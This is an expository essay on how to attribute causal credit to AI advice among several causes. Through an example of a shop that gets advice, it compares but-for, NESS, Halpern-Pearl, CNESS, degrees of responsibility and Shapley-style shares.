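# Crediting AI advice among many causes: actual causation, degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares

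## What is being asked when AI advice is credited with an outcome?

Causal attribution means tracing a particular result back to the events that produced it, and sometimes dividing the result among them. Courts do it when they decide who pays for an injury, and historians do it when they argue about the origins of a war. Attribution is harder for advice because advice has no effect until somebody acts on it, that person may have heard the same thing elsewhere, and the result can take years to arrive. Attribution matters more as people take more advice from AI systems. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites an earlier experiment in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

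Suppose an AI advises a shopkeeper to open an online store, and a friend gives her the same advice. She is willing to act on advice, a bank lends her the money, and two years later the shop is still trading. The company behind the AI would like to say that its product saved the shop, but the friend and the bank could each claim the same credit.

### The shop as a causal model

A structural causal model is a set of variables together with equations that fix the value of each variable from the values of others. The shop needs five variables, each equal to 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not: A (the AI's advice), F (the friend's advice), H (the shopkeeper's willingness to act on advice), L (the loan) and Y (the shop still trading after two years). A single equation connects them:

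Y = H and L and (A or F)

So the shop survives if the owner is willing, the bank lends, and at least one of the two advisers speaks up. In the actual case all five variables equal 1.

*Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock 2021) explains that the right-hand side of each equation determines the left-hand side, and not the other way round. The effects of an intervention follow the same direction. An intervention sets a variable directly, overriding whatever normally determines it, and the remaining equations then determine everything downstream. *Causal Models* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of a gas grill, where the flame depends on the gas and the igniter, and how the meat cooks depends on the flame. Forcing the flame down to low makes the meat rare but doesn't move the gas knob.

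A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened in this very case if something had been different. We work one out by keeping the actual values, making the intervention, and solving the equations again.

| Intervention | A | F | H | L | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (what happened) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No AI advice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No advice from the friend | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
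| No advice from either | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Owner unwilling to act | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No loan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second row is troublesome because either adviser's advice was enough to keep the shop trading. Without the AI's advice, the shop would have survived on the friend's, and the reverse is also true. If neither had given advice, the shop would have closed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference", but neither adviser alone made a difference to whether this shop survived.

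These answers are only as good as the equation. It omits conditions such as a working internet connection and the absence of a flood, and assumes they stayed favourable. It also leaves out chance, although a real online store would at most improve the shop's odds. (Lewis handled chancy cases by asking whether the outcome would have been much less likely without the cause.) And it assumes that the advice doesn't affect the owner's willingness, whereas *Tailored to you* also cites evidence that people adopted badly justified moral advice from an AI at low rates. Better advice may therefore change H as well as A.

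A more damaging possibility is that the equation is wrong about the friend. Suppose the shopkeeper trusts the AI and never listens to friends. Then the right equation is Y = H and L and A, and the second row changes, because without the AI's advice there would be no shop. Everything that actually happened is the same under both equations. Halpern and Pearl accept this consequence in *Causes and Explanations*. On their account, every causal claim is relative to a model, and two closely related models can give different answers about whether C caused E. They regard this as an advantage because the dispute becomes one about which model describes the situation better. That seems right, but when the possible cause is advice, settling the dispute depends heavily on a fact about the shopkeeper's mind that nobody wrote down at the time.

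### Helping shops and saving this shop

Philosophers distinguish type causation, as in the general claim "Advice of this kind helps shops", from token causation, which concerns a single case, as in "This advice saved this shop". *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) suggests that scientists mostly care about type causation.

Researchers can test the general claim by experiment. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues ran a randomised trial with small businesses in Kenya. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn’t Who Uses It Most*, half of 640 entrepreneurs got a WhatsApp assistant built on GPT-4, and the other half got standard training guides from the International Labour Organization. Random assignment is an intervention in the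 sense above, because chance determines who gets the assistant, rather than the owner's ambition or education.

Otis and colleagues could not detect an average effect on revenues and profits, but the effect differed with how well a business was doing at the start. Owners whose businesses were doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who were doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, but the weaker performers tended to pick generic suggestions such as price cuts and advertising, while the stronger ones adapted the advice to their business, for instance by adding gaming accessories to a cybercafe. The assistant dates from early in the generative AI era, so the sizes of these effects may not hold for current systems. Still, the pattern rules out applying the average result to any particular shop. It also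 shows that the shop equation is incomplete, because it allows advice to help or do nothing but never to hurt.

Even a real, positive average effect does not establish that the advice made a difference in a particular case. In a trial that randomised the AI's advice across many shops, all following the equation, the advice would change the outcome only where the owner is willing, the bank lends and no friend has said the same thing. If those shops make up 20% of the total, the trial will correctly show that AI advice raises survival by 20 percentage points. But removing the AI's advice would have changed nothing for the shopkeeper whose friend did say the same thing.

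*Probability of Root Cause* (2026) makes the same point about diet, which can cause high blood pressure in a population without having caused it in a given patient. Its standard for the individual case is whether intervening on the supposed cause would change that person's outcome. If we apply this standard strictly to the shop, the AI gets no credit for its survival, and by the same reasoning neither does the friend. Many people will find that hard to accept, which is one reason to want a subtler standard.

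Courts regularly have to treat general and single-case claims separately. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, describe a suit by more than three thousand women who claimed that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes and then that it had caused theirs. The court found that they had not established the general claim for the three lower doses. It was willing to consider that claim for the highest dose, 80 mg, but found that the plaintiffs could not establish the individual claim in the two test cases.

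Dawid and Musio explain why the individual claim is harder by comparing it with other questions about a single person. In the shop example, a forecaster asks whether a shop that has just gone online will survive. Someone working backwards asks whether a surviving shop had AI advice. An owner making a decision compares her prospects with and without the AI. Each question involves an unknown event whose probability can be estimated from data on similar shops. In attribution, everyone agrees that the AI gave the advice and that the shop is trading, but they dispute the relation between these two facts. Dawid and Musio argue that data can narrow this uncertainty but cannot in general remove it.

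### Four questions in one word

To "credit" the AI with the shop's survival could mean at least four things, and different families of rules answer them.

**Was the advice a cause at all?** This is a yes-or-no question, and definitions of actual causation are meant to answer it. An actual cause is an event that caused a particular outcome in a particular case, under some stated definition. The equation alone is not enough to identify one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on causal models points out that even a model of one particular episode describes possible as well as actual behaviour, so identifying which events were causes requires a further criterion.

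**How close was the advice to being decisive?** In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern compare an election won 11–0 with one won 6–5. Under their definition, every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory in both elections, but each vote seems to matter less in the landslide. Their degree of responsibility measures how close a cause was to being decisive, on a scale from 0 to 1. The degrees for different causes need not add up to any fixed total, so a degree of one half does not mean that the cause produced half the result.

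**What share of the result is due to the advice?** The shares of all the causes must add up to the whole result, as when people divide a bonus or a bill. Rules for this come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of dividing what a group produces. The best known is the Shapley value, which averages what each cause adds over all the orders in which the causes could be introduced. Using the word "share" only for these rules is safest, because readers could misread a "share" that isn't part of a fixed total.

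**How much should the adviser be paid or blamed?** The answer depends on more than what happened. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose treatment kills a patient through a side effect the doctor didn't know about. The treatment caused the death, perhaps with the highest degree of responsibility, but the doctor may deserve no blame. Their measure of blame therefore uses the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected, given its beliefs before acting. They acknowledge that they leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives, both of which a moral verdict needs. Payment also depends on how the prospect of it changes future advice. So the relevant rules include measures of blame, liability rules and incentive schemes.

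Philosophers disagree about whether the middle two questions concern causation at all. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, survey proposals for measuring how much of a cause something was and find that they give very different results. In a forest fire, oxygen scores high on how necessary it was, because nothing burns without it, while lightning scores high on how close it came to being sufficient, because forests always contain oxygen but rarely burn. Baron and colleagues conclude that causation does not come in degrees and that people should talk directly about whatever graded thing they care about. For example, if one factory put more poison into a lake than another, people can say it caused more pollution without adding that it was more of a cause. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues the opposite,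 pointing to how much ordinary thought and talk relies on a graded notion of causation.

We can accept the warning about rival measures without taking a side in that dispute. It applies with some force to the shop, because the shop either survives or doesn't. If the outcome were revenue, we could at least ask how many extra sales the advice brought in. For survival, any number we give for the AI's share has to come from a rule, and we have to justify our choice of rule.

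### What to ask of a rule

A defence would have to meet the four requirements below. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how to divide blame among several agents whose joint performance falls short of the best they could have achieved, and sets out formal properties that a good method should have. Three of the requirements adapt these properties from blame to credit, and the other concerns evidence.

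**It gives nothing to a non-cause.** Triantafyllou and colleagues call this requirement invariance. An agent gets zero if adding it to any group of the others never changes the total. A horoscope that the shopkeeper read but that appears nowhere in the equation should get zero on this test. Chockler and Halpern also assign zero to non-causes, but they mean events that fail their definition of an actual cause. Suppose the friend had meant to speak only if the AI did not, and so kept quiet. Her unused plan caused nothing, so she can get zero under Chockler and Halpern's condition. Invariance doesn't require a zero for her, because her plan would have saved the shop without the AI.

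Shapley shares sum exactly to the total effect, a property called efficiency. Efficiency rules out a method that scores every agent zero, which Triantafyllou and colleagues note has all their other basic properties but provides no information. But someone who only wants to know how close the advice came to being decisive doesn't need efficiency, because there is no total to divide.

**Someone can compute it from evidence they can get.** Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility assumes that all the relevant facts, and how the world works, are known. *From Type to Token* (2026) raises the same difficulty for Halpern and Pearl's account of causation, which presupposes the full set of equations and the actual circumstances, and argues that refining the definition does not help anyone estimate them. The shopkeeper can probably confirm that she heard from both advisers and that the loan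 came through, but whether she would have acted on the friend's word alone is harder to establish. For such cases, Triantafyllou and colleagues add a safeguard, named after the jurist William Blackstone, that no agent should get more blame merely because the person assigning it is unsure how the agents behave. The equivalent for credit would be that an adviser should not get more of it merely because the record is incomplete.

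**A good rule rewards better advice.** Triantafyllou and colleagues call their version of this requirement performance monotonicity. If one agent switches to behaviour with an equal or higher expected return while everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, that agent's blame must not go up. For an adviser, this means credit must not go down when the advice improves. The requirement uses expected return, which matters because shops sometimes fail after good advice or prosper after bad advice, so a rule that looks only at how one shop turned out will partly reward luck. Such a rule may also reward the choice of client. In the Kenyan trial, similar advice was associated with gains for some owners and losses for others, so an adviser paid by results might earn more by finding capable shopkeepers than by giving better advice.

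Triantafyllou and colleagues compare several rules, including one of their own, and none has all the desirable properties on their list.

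## Was the advice a cause of the outcome at all?

Under the but-for test, the simplest test of causation, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the shop example, the loan and the owner's willingness pass this test, but neither piece of advice does, even though the shop needed advice.

This is a case of overdetermination, where two or more causes are present and each would have been enough on its own. It is probably common with AI advice, since a friend or an accountant would often make the same sensible suggestions. An adviser trying to pass the but-for test would do best to give advice that nobody else gives, which may not help shopkeepers.

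### Necessary parts of sufficient sets

In the 1980s the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS). To apply the test, we look for a set of conditions that actually held and together guaranteed the outcome. An event in the set is a cause if the remaining conditions would not have guaranteed the outcome on their own.

The AI's advice passes the test. Together, the AI's advice, the owner's willingness and the bank's loan guarantee that the shop survives. Without the advice, the other two don't guarantee survival, because a willing owner with a loan still fails if nobody advises her. The friend's advice passes for the same reason when it replaces the AI's in the set. The test works because it lets us leave the friend's advice out of the set when we examine the AI's. A horoscope fails because any set that guarantees survival with the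 horoscope also guarantees it without the horoscope.

It is harder to decide what guaranteed the outcome. Suppose the friend's advice came in a letter that the owner never opened. Wright's answer to such cases is that the letter, the willingness and the loan were not sufficient to save the shop, because the owner never read the letter. If they had been sufficient, the unopened letter would count as having helped to save the shop. Wright's answer seems right, but it requires us to describe the steps between the advice and the outcome, which we can do with structural causal models.

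### Freezing part of what happened

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 2001 and updated it in 2005, and Halpern changed it again in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. Under this modified definition, a candidate X (one event, or several taken together) is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X and the outcome both happened.
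- **AC2.** There is a group of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we freeze them at their actual values and change X, the outcome does not happen.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

AC3 excludes any cause that contains unnecessary parts. Without it, "the loan and the horoscope" would count as a cause of the shop's survival. AC2 is the but-for test, except that we can hold parts of the actual story fixed while we make the change. If we hold nothing fixed, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test, so any but-for cause that consists of a single event is also an actual cause.

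In the shop equation, Y = H and L and (A or F), the owner's willingness (H) and the loan (L) are but-for causes, so each is also an actual cause. The AI's advice (A) is not a cause by itself. When we set A to 0, we may freeze any combination of F, H and L, but only at their actual value of 1, so the friend's advice (F) keeps the shop open every time. Setting both A and F to 0 closes the shop, and neither change does so alone, so the two pieces of advice are jointly a cause, and the AI's advice is part of that cause.

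The causes are therefore the willingness, the loan, and the two pieces of advice taken together. Halpern thinks it is arguably an advantage that the definition distinguishes this shop from one that needed both advisers, where each piece of advice would be a cause by itself. He also remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his definition. If we follow him, the AI's advice helped to cause the shop's survival, but only as part of a cause that also includes the friend's advice.

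The earlier versions are more generous. They let us set the other variables to values they never had, so we can imagine the friend silent and observe that the AI's advice then decides everything. Under both versions, A alone is a cause and F alone is a cause. This freedom needs a safeguard, and the 2001 safeguard was too weak. Suppose the AI suggests a market stall, the owner ignores it, and the shop survives on the friend's idea of going online. A stall would have worked too. Under the 2001 definition we may imagine that the owner took up the stall and that the friend kept quiet. In that imagined case the AI's advice is decisive, so advice that the owner ignored counts as a cause. (The original counterexample, by Hopkins and Pearl, is about a man who loads a gun that nobody fires.)

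The 2005 definition blocks this result by requiring the outcome to still occur when we make only some of the imagined changes. If we silence the friend but let the owner go on ignoring the AI, the shop closes, so the ignored advice is not a cause. Oddly, though, when one candidate beats another by 17 votes to 2, the losing voters become causes of the victory only if we add a third candidate for whom nobody voted. The modified definition avoids this. Halpern proves that it is also the strictest of the three, since any part of a cause under it is a cause under both earlier ones.

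### The letter the owner never opened

Preemption happens when one cause produces the outcome and stops a backup from doing so. Suppose the shopkeeper acts on the AI's advice while a letter from her friend with the same advice sits unopened. Without the AI, she would have opened the letter and gone online anyway. Most people would say that the AI's advice saved the shop and the letter did nothing. The but-for test can't distinguish them, because the shop would still have survived if either one alone had been removed.

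The original equation can't separate them either. It still gives the right outcome for every combination of advice, willingness and loan, so the modified definition again makes the AI and the friend a joint cause. To tell them apart, we need variables for what happened in between. Let P be 1 if the owner acts on the AI's advice, and Q be 1 if she acts on the friend's:

P = A and H

Q = F and H and not P

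Y = L and (P or Q)

In the actual case P is 1 and Q is 0. Here is what happens when we take away each piece of advice:

| Change | Frozen | P | Q | Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI advice | Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No AI advice | Q at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No letter | Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No letter | Q at 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows that the AI's advice is a cause by itself. If we hold fixed that the owner did not act on the letter, whether the shop stays open depends on the AI's advice. Holding other facts fixed never makes the shop depend on the letter, because P stays at 1 and the shop stays open without it. The letter isn't part of a cause either, because any group of variables that includes it and closes the shop when changed contains a smaller group that also does.

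Adding P without Q would not have been enough. The last equation would then be Y = L and (P or (F and H)), and F and H were both 1, so holding them at those values keeps the backup ready. Q is the only variable whose actual value blocks the backup. Whether the AI counts as a cause therefore depends on including a variable for something that did not happen. A chat log can be evidence that the AI gave the advice, and perhaps that the owner followed it, but not that a letter from somebody else stayed shut.

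### Who chooses the variables?

If adding a variable can change the verdict, whoever builds the model may be able to choose the verdict. We can adapt Halpern's forest-fire example to the shop. In the original story, the owner heard both advisers. Suppose we add three variables: "only the AI advised", "only the friend advised" and "both advised". The shop survives if the owner is willing, the bank lends and any of the three is true. The new model gives the same outcome as the old one for every combination of advice, willingness and loan. But we can now hold the two "only" variables at 0 and take away the AI's advice. None of the three is then true, so the shop closes, and the AI's advice becomes a cause by itself, as does the friend's by the same reasoning.

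The problem gets worse if we add just one of the three variables. Let B be "only the friend advised", and let Y = H and L and (A or B). The outcomes are the same again, but now the AI's advice is a cause and the friend's is not even part of one. An AI company could put forward this model, and the friend could put forward the same model with the roles swapped. They would still agree about every event and about what would have happened to the shop under any combination of advice.

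Halpern thinks this sensitivity is desirable. On his view, variables that describe a mechanism belong in the model if we care about the mechanism, and including only B shows that we care only about whether the AI was behind the result. This is convincing for the unopened letter but much less so for B. The post office could lose the letter, so we can imagine stopping the owner from acting on it while changing nothing else. B, "only the friend advised", just restates A and F, so nobody could keep it false while the AI is silent and the friend is talking. We could exclude B by admitting only variables that somebody could change separately, but we would still have to decide how finely to divide a story that runs for two years.

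Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is the right one, and that the most we can do is show that a definition is useful.

### Precautions and echoes

Some cases have the same equation even though people judge them differently. Suppose the AI recommends fraud protection, the owner installs it, and no fraudster ever attacks. The shop survives if it has protection or if nobody attacks it. This has the same form as "the AI advises or the friend advises", so under the modified definition the protection and the absence of an attack are jointly a cause of the survival, though most people would say that the protection did nothing. In the standard version of the problem, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that an assassin has decided not to poison. If being part of a cause is enough for credit, an AI gets some credit for every unneeded precaution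 that someone takes on its advice.

Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock proposed to handle such cases by considering what is normal. A witness is an altered case in which the outcome does not occur, and it counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. An unprotected shop that is attacked is arguably not as normal as a protected shop that nobody attacks, so the protection does not count as a cause. A shopkeeper who gets no advice is at least as normal as one who gets the same advice twice, so both advisers still count as causes.

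In their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour argue that normality does more harm than good. Their main example is a preemption story in which Suzy's rock breaks a bottle just before Billy's would have. It has the same structure as the unopened letter. To show that the AI's advice was a cause, we needed a witness in which the AI is silent, the letter is there, the owner is willing, and she still does not act on the letter. That is strange, because the story assumes that she would have acted on it. If we rule the witness out as abnormal, the AI and the letter become a joint cause again, and the gain from adding Q disappears. Halpern notices this problem with the rocks and answers that the witness is not so abnormal after all. Rosenberg and Glymour compare this answer to arguing "I need it to be the case that p; therefore, p".

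Halpern also concedes that the proposal fails when everything goes as usual. If a gardener normally waters her plants, a day without watering is less normal than what happened, so her watering does not count as a cause of the plants' survival. Under the same rule, an AI would perversely lose credit for its advice by being dependable. If it reliably gave every client the right suggestion, its silence would be abnormal, so its advice would stop counting as a cause.

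Halpern responds by comparing candidates and favouring those with the most normal witnesses, which gives the right verdict about the gardener. Rosenberg and Glymour examine this version, another that uses probabilities, and a last one that counts the interventions a witness requires. They find that none gives a satisfactory account of Suzy and Billy, which the plain modified definition handles well. Counting interventions is especially awkward because freezing a variable at its actual value is an intervention, so the closer we keep to the actual story, the more it counts against the candidate. Their objections seem decisive to me only where advice competes with a backup. For precautions, some appeal to what is normal still looks hard to avoid.

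Rosenberg and Glymour's most troubling example does not depend on normality. A gang leader and an obedient henchman shoot a victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. The henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. Under the modified definition, the leader is a cause of the death and the henchman is not even part of a cause, because removing the leader's action removes both shots. Rosenberg and Glymour call this result morally intolerable, and say that anyone who accepts it needs a principle that separates responsibility from causation.

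The same structure appears when an AI echoes its user. Suppose the owner tells the AI what her friend suggested, and the AI repeats it back as advice, so that A = F. Without the friend's suggestion, the AI would not have given its advice and the shop would not have survived, so the friend's suggestion is a cause by itself. Removing the AI's advice alone changes nothing, and the pair is no longer minimal because the friend's suggestion is enough. The AI therefore gets no credit, which seems much more acceptable than acquitting the henchman. If the friend had got her idea from the AI, the AI would get the credit and the friend would get none. Perhaps we judge the henchman harshly because he could have refused, whereas we don't mind if an echo gets no credit. If so, the henchman example is a stronger objection to using the definition to assign guilt than to using it to trace where good advice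 came from.

### Rival definitions

Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that the trouble with counterfactual accounts is systematic, because the strategy they use to handle overdetermination and preemption gives wrong answers about switches. A switch selects one of two routes to the same result. Suppose the AI recommends one of two payment providers, the owner uses it, and the shop survives. If both providers would have worked equally well, the choice made no difference to the shop's survival.

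Under the modified definition, the recommendation is not a cause by itself. Halpern concludes the same about an engineer who diverts a train between two clear tracks that later rejoin. But the recommendation is part of a cause, because the shop would have closed if the AI had recommended the second provider and that provider had been broken, and neither change alone would have closed it. So under the generous reading, where the AI got some credit alongside the friend, it also gets credit for a choice between providers that made no difference to the outcome.

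In *Dynamic Causality*, Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2023) argue that Halpern's modified definition gives counterintuitive results even for some simple causal models, and they propose a different way of interpreting the equations. Their definition agrees with Halpern's on the widely discussed examples, gives what they consider intuitive answers on their own examples, and has lower computational complexity. In a follow-up, *Temporal Causal Reasoning with (Non-Recursive) Structural Equation Models*, Gladyshev (2025) treats structural equations as processes that unfold over time. This is attractive for preemption, which depends on the order of events, although Halpern reports that adding time indexes to the variables changes nothing essential in his analysis of the rock-throwing example.

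Sander Beckers's Counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, combines Wright's NESS test with a requirement that the cause make a difference. The event must be a necessary element of a set sufficient for the outcome, either directly or through a chain of such steps. There must also be an alternative to the event that would not have produced the outcome by the same route. In the original shop, the AI's advice passes the NESS test, and the AI's silence would not have produced survival, so the advice is a cause by itself. The recommendation of a payment provider also passes the NESS test, but recommending the other provider would have produced survival in the same way, so the recommendation is not a cause.

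The table applies four definitions to the AI's part in each story.

| Story | But-for | 2005 Halpern–Pearl | Modified Halpern–Pearl | CNESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owner hears the AI and the friend | No | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |
| She acts on the AI's advice and leaves the letter shut | No | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| The AI repeats the friend's suggestion | No | Cause | No | Cause |
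| The AI picks one of two good providers | No | Cause | Part of a cause | No |
| The AI recommends protection that nobody needed | No | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause |

CNESS gives the most natural answers in the first, second and fourth rows. It also counts the henchman as a cause of the death. But it counts the echo and the needless precaution as causes too. Any definition that relies only on the equations and accepts two advisers as separate causes must also count the precaution. No definition in the table matches ordinary judgement in every row, so anyone who wants to credit an AI with an outcome has to say which definition they are using and accept its odd results.

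### When advice only improves the odds

Advice rarely guarantees an outcome. Rosenberg and Glymour explain that Halpern handles chance by keeping his deterministic definition of causation and moving the uncertainty into background facts. For each way those facts could have been, the definition settles whether the advice was a cause. We then add up the probabilities of the cases in which it was, which gives the probability that the advice caused the outcome.

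Suppose we think there is a 70% chance that the owner would have acted on the friend's word alone. If she would have, the AI's advice and the friend's are each part of a cause. If she wouldn't have, the AI's advice is a but-for cause and the friend's did nothing. So the AI's advice has a 30% probability of being a cause by itself and a 70% probability of being only part of one. The friend's advice has a 70% probability of being part of a cause and no chance of being one by itself.

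This recipe carries over any fault in the underlying definition. Rosenberg and Glymour suppose that the henchman obeys only with some probability. The probability that he was a cause of the death remains zero, however likely he is to obey.

Luke Fenton-Glynn instead builds chance into the definition. In his 2017 extension of Halpern and Pearl's account, changing the cause need only make the outcome less likely, not prevent it. The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose 100 shops take an AI's advice and 60 survive, where 50 would have survived without it, and the advice hurts none of them. If hidden facts determine whether each shop survives, the advice was a but-for cause for 10 of the 60 survivors, so a survivor picked at random has a one-in-six probability of owing its survival to the AI. Now suppose there are no such hidden facts, and the advice simply raises every shop's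 chance of survival from 50% to 60%. In a model with only these two variables, Fenton-Glynn's condition makes the advice a cause in all 60 cases. We cannot determine from survival figures alone which description of chance is right, and an AI company would have reason to prefer the second because it credits the advice with more survivals.

Another extension of causal models, by Beckers, lets an equation have several possible results. When we work out what would have happened, any equation whose inputs stay the same keeps the result it actually had. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) notes that very few studies deal with actual causation where actions have unpredictable effects. It credits Beckers with making causal models more expressive, but finds it unclear how they would represent various features of changing situations. The shop's two years of trading after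 the advice are a changing situation, so this limitation applies to it.

### The cost of finding every cause

We could check the shop by hand because it has few variables. In general, we have to search for the right variables to freeze, and each additional variable doubles the number of combinations. Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, which means that we can check a proposed witness quickly, but no known method always finds one quickly. Checking a candidate made of several events is harder, because we also have to show that no smaller part of it would also qualify.

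Causation is even harder to compute under earlier versions of the definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and Halpern (2014) report in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* that deciding causation under the 2001 definition is NP-complete when every variable has two values, and harder in general. They show that the 2005 revision, which fixed the problem of ignored advice, raised the complexity further. The modified definition is easier to compute largely because it only lets us freeze variables at their actual values.

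Measures such as the degree of responsibility depend on all the actual causes of an outcome. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) describe their procedure in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* as the first that provably lists every actual cause under the modified definition and nothing else. Earlier exact methods return a single smallest cause, and other methods are not guaranteed to find all the causes.

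The procedure works backwards from the opposite outcome. For the shop, it would start with a closed shop and use the equations to find every combination of values that leads there. It then goes through the possible sets of interventions, splits each set into events to change and events to freeze, and checks whether a combination on the list fits the actual case. Finally, it discards any candidate that contains a smaller one. In Woydt and colleagues' example of a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist could have started alone, the procedure returns only the joint cause, as we found for the two advisers.

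In the worst case, the number of checks grows as 3 to the power of the number of variables upstream of the outcome, because each variable may be changed, frozen or left alone. The preemption model has six such variables, so it needs at most 729 checks, but a model with fourteen could need nearly 4.8 million. In tests on random models with at least ten variables, shortcuts removed on average over 97% of the candidate sets when the variables had many connections, and 73–94% when they had few. The procedure was typically more than ten times faster than brute-force search, though slower than methods that look for only one cause.

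Memory is the tighter limit. All 390 test models, with up to 15 variables, ran on one machine with 32 GB, but models with 16 variables ran out of memory. Since each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the combinations to store, a machine with twice the memory could handle roughly one more variable. The procedure also needs every equation in advance, including the one for what the owner would have done with her friend's letter.

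## How close did the advice come to being decisive?

Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the AI's advice was part of a cause of the shop's survival. It would still have been part of a cause if thirty friends had given the same advice instead of one. The AI mattered less in the second case, and a yes-or-no verdict can't express that. Chockler and Halpern designed the degree of responsibility to express it:

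degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of changes to the actual facts that would make the outcome depend on the cause. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0.

When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any single vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, each vote for the winner is decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In a 1001–0 win, the degree is 1/501.

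In the shop example, the owner's willingness and the loan were each decisive as things stood, so both get a responsibility of 1. The AI's advice would have been decisive if the friend had kept quiet. That is one change, so the AI gets 1/2. The friend gets 1/2 for the same reason.

These four degrees are not shares, because nothing in the rule makes them add up to a fixed total. They add up to 3, although only one shop survived. If the shop had needed both advisers, all four degrees would be 1 and the total would be 4. The voters' degrees add up to 6 after the 6–5 win and to less than 2 after the 11–0 win. The two advisers' degrees happen to add up to 1, as they would if the advisers had split the credit for the advice, but we worked out each degree separately.

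The degree is easier to interpret as a measure of backups. The shop needed the loan but could have done without either one of the advisers. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree to measure how well a system tolerates faults, because a part with a degree of 1 can bring the system down on its own. They also say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The degree doesn't depend on how many other things were equally critical, so a voter on the winning side has a degree of 1 in both a 100–99 election and a 1–0 election.

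### Two ways of counting

As Aleksandrowicz and colleagues point out, Chockler and Halpern built their measure on the original definition of causation, which lets ignored advice count as a cause. In the market stall story, the AI's advice would have been decisive only if the owner had taken it up and the friend had kept quiet. Because that requires two changes, the advice gets a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

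Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, use a version that fits the modified definition:

degree of responsibility = 1/(number of events in the cause + number of variables frozen)

If an event belongs to several causes, or if there are several ways to freeze variables, we use the smallest total. The results for the elections don't change, since any six of the eleven voters jointly form a cause of the 11–0 win. The result for the original shop doesn't change either. The ignored stall now gets 0, because it isn't part of any cause.

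However, Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, describes a variation that brings the problem back. In the shop example, this would mean that the friend speaks up only because the owner has ignored the AI. If the AI had never suggested the stall but the owner had been set on opening one anyway, the friend would have kept quiet and the shop would have closed. The AI's suggestion and the owner's refusal are therefore jointly a cause under the modified definition, and the ignored advice gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. Beckers's own definition, CNESS, avoids this result because the suggestion did nothing to bring about the shop's survival.

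The two counts also disagree about the letter that the owner never opened. To make the AI's advice decisive, we held fixed the fact that she did not act on the letter. We changed nothing about the actual story, so k is 0 and Chockler and Halpern's count gives the AI a degree of 1. The newer count charges for frozen variables as well as for changed ones. It finds one event and one frozen variable, so the AI gets 1/2. The letter gets 0 either way. (The wording of the original rule in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) also charges for variables that keep their actual values, and it too would give the AI 1/2.)

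Chockler and Halpern accept that 1/2 can be the better answer. It may be unreasonable to imagine that the owner hears nothing from the AI and still doesn't use her friend's advice. If we rule that out, we have to imagine that the friend never wrote, which counts as one change and gives 1/2.

A degree of 1/2 seems right as a measure of how badly the shop needed the AI, since a backup was waiting in the envelope. But then the AI's degree is the same whether the owner relied on it alone or heard the same advice from both advisers, and only the friend's degree changes. The AI company would presumably argue for 1, so it's best to agree on how to count before anyone calculates the degree.

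Finding the smallest total can also take a lot of computation. Alechina and colleagues prove that computing the degree of responsibility is NP-complete even when no equation contains a "not", although checking whether something is a cause is fast in that case. Computing the degree is also fast if every equation joins conditions only with "and", but modelling two interchangeable advisers requires an "or".

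### What the count leaves out

Suppose three friends gave the shopkeeper the same advice as the AI. If each friend has a separate variable, the AI's advice is decisive only when all three friends' advice is removed, so the AI's degree of responsibility is 1/4. If a single variable represents what her friends told her, the AI's degree is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern show the same effect with the 11–0 election, where treating ten of the voters as a single variable raises the remaining voter's degree from 1/6 to 1/2.

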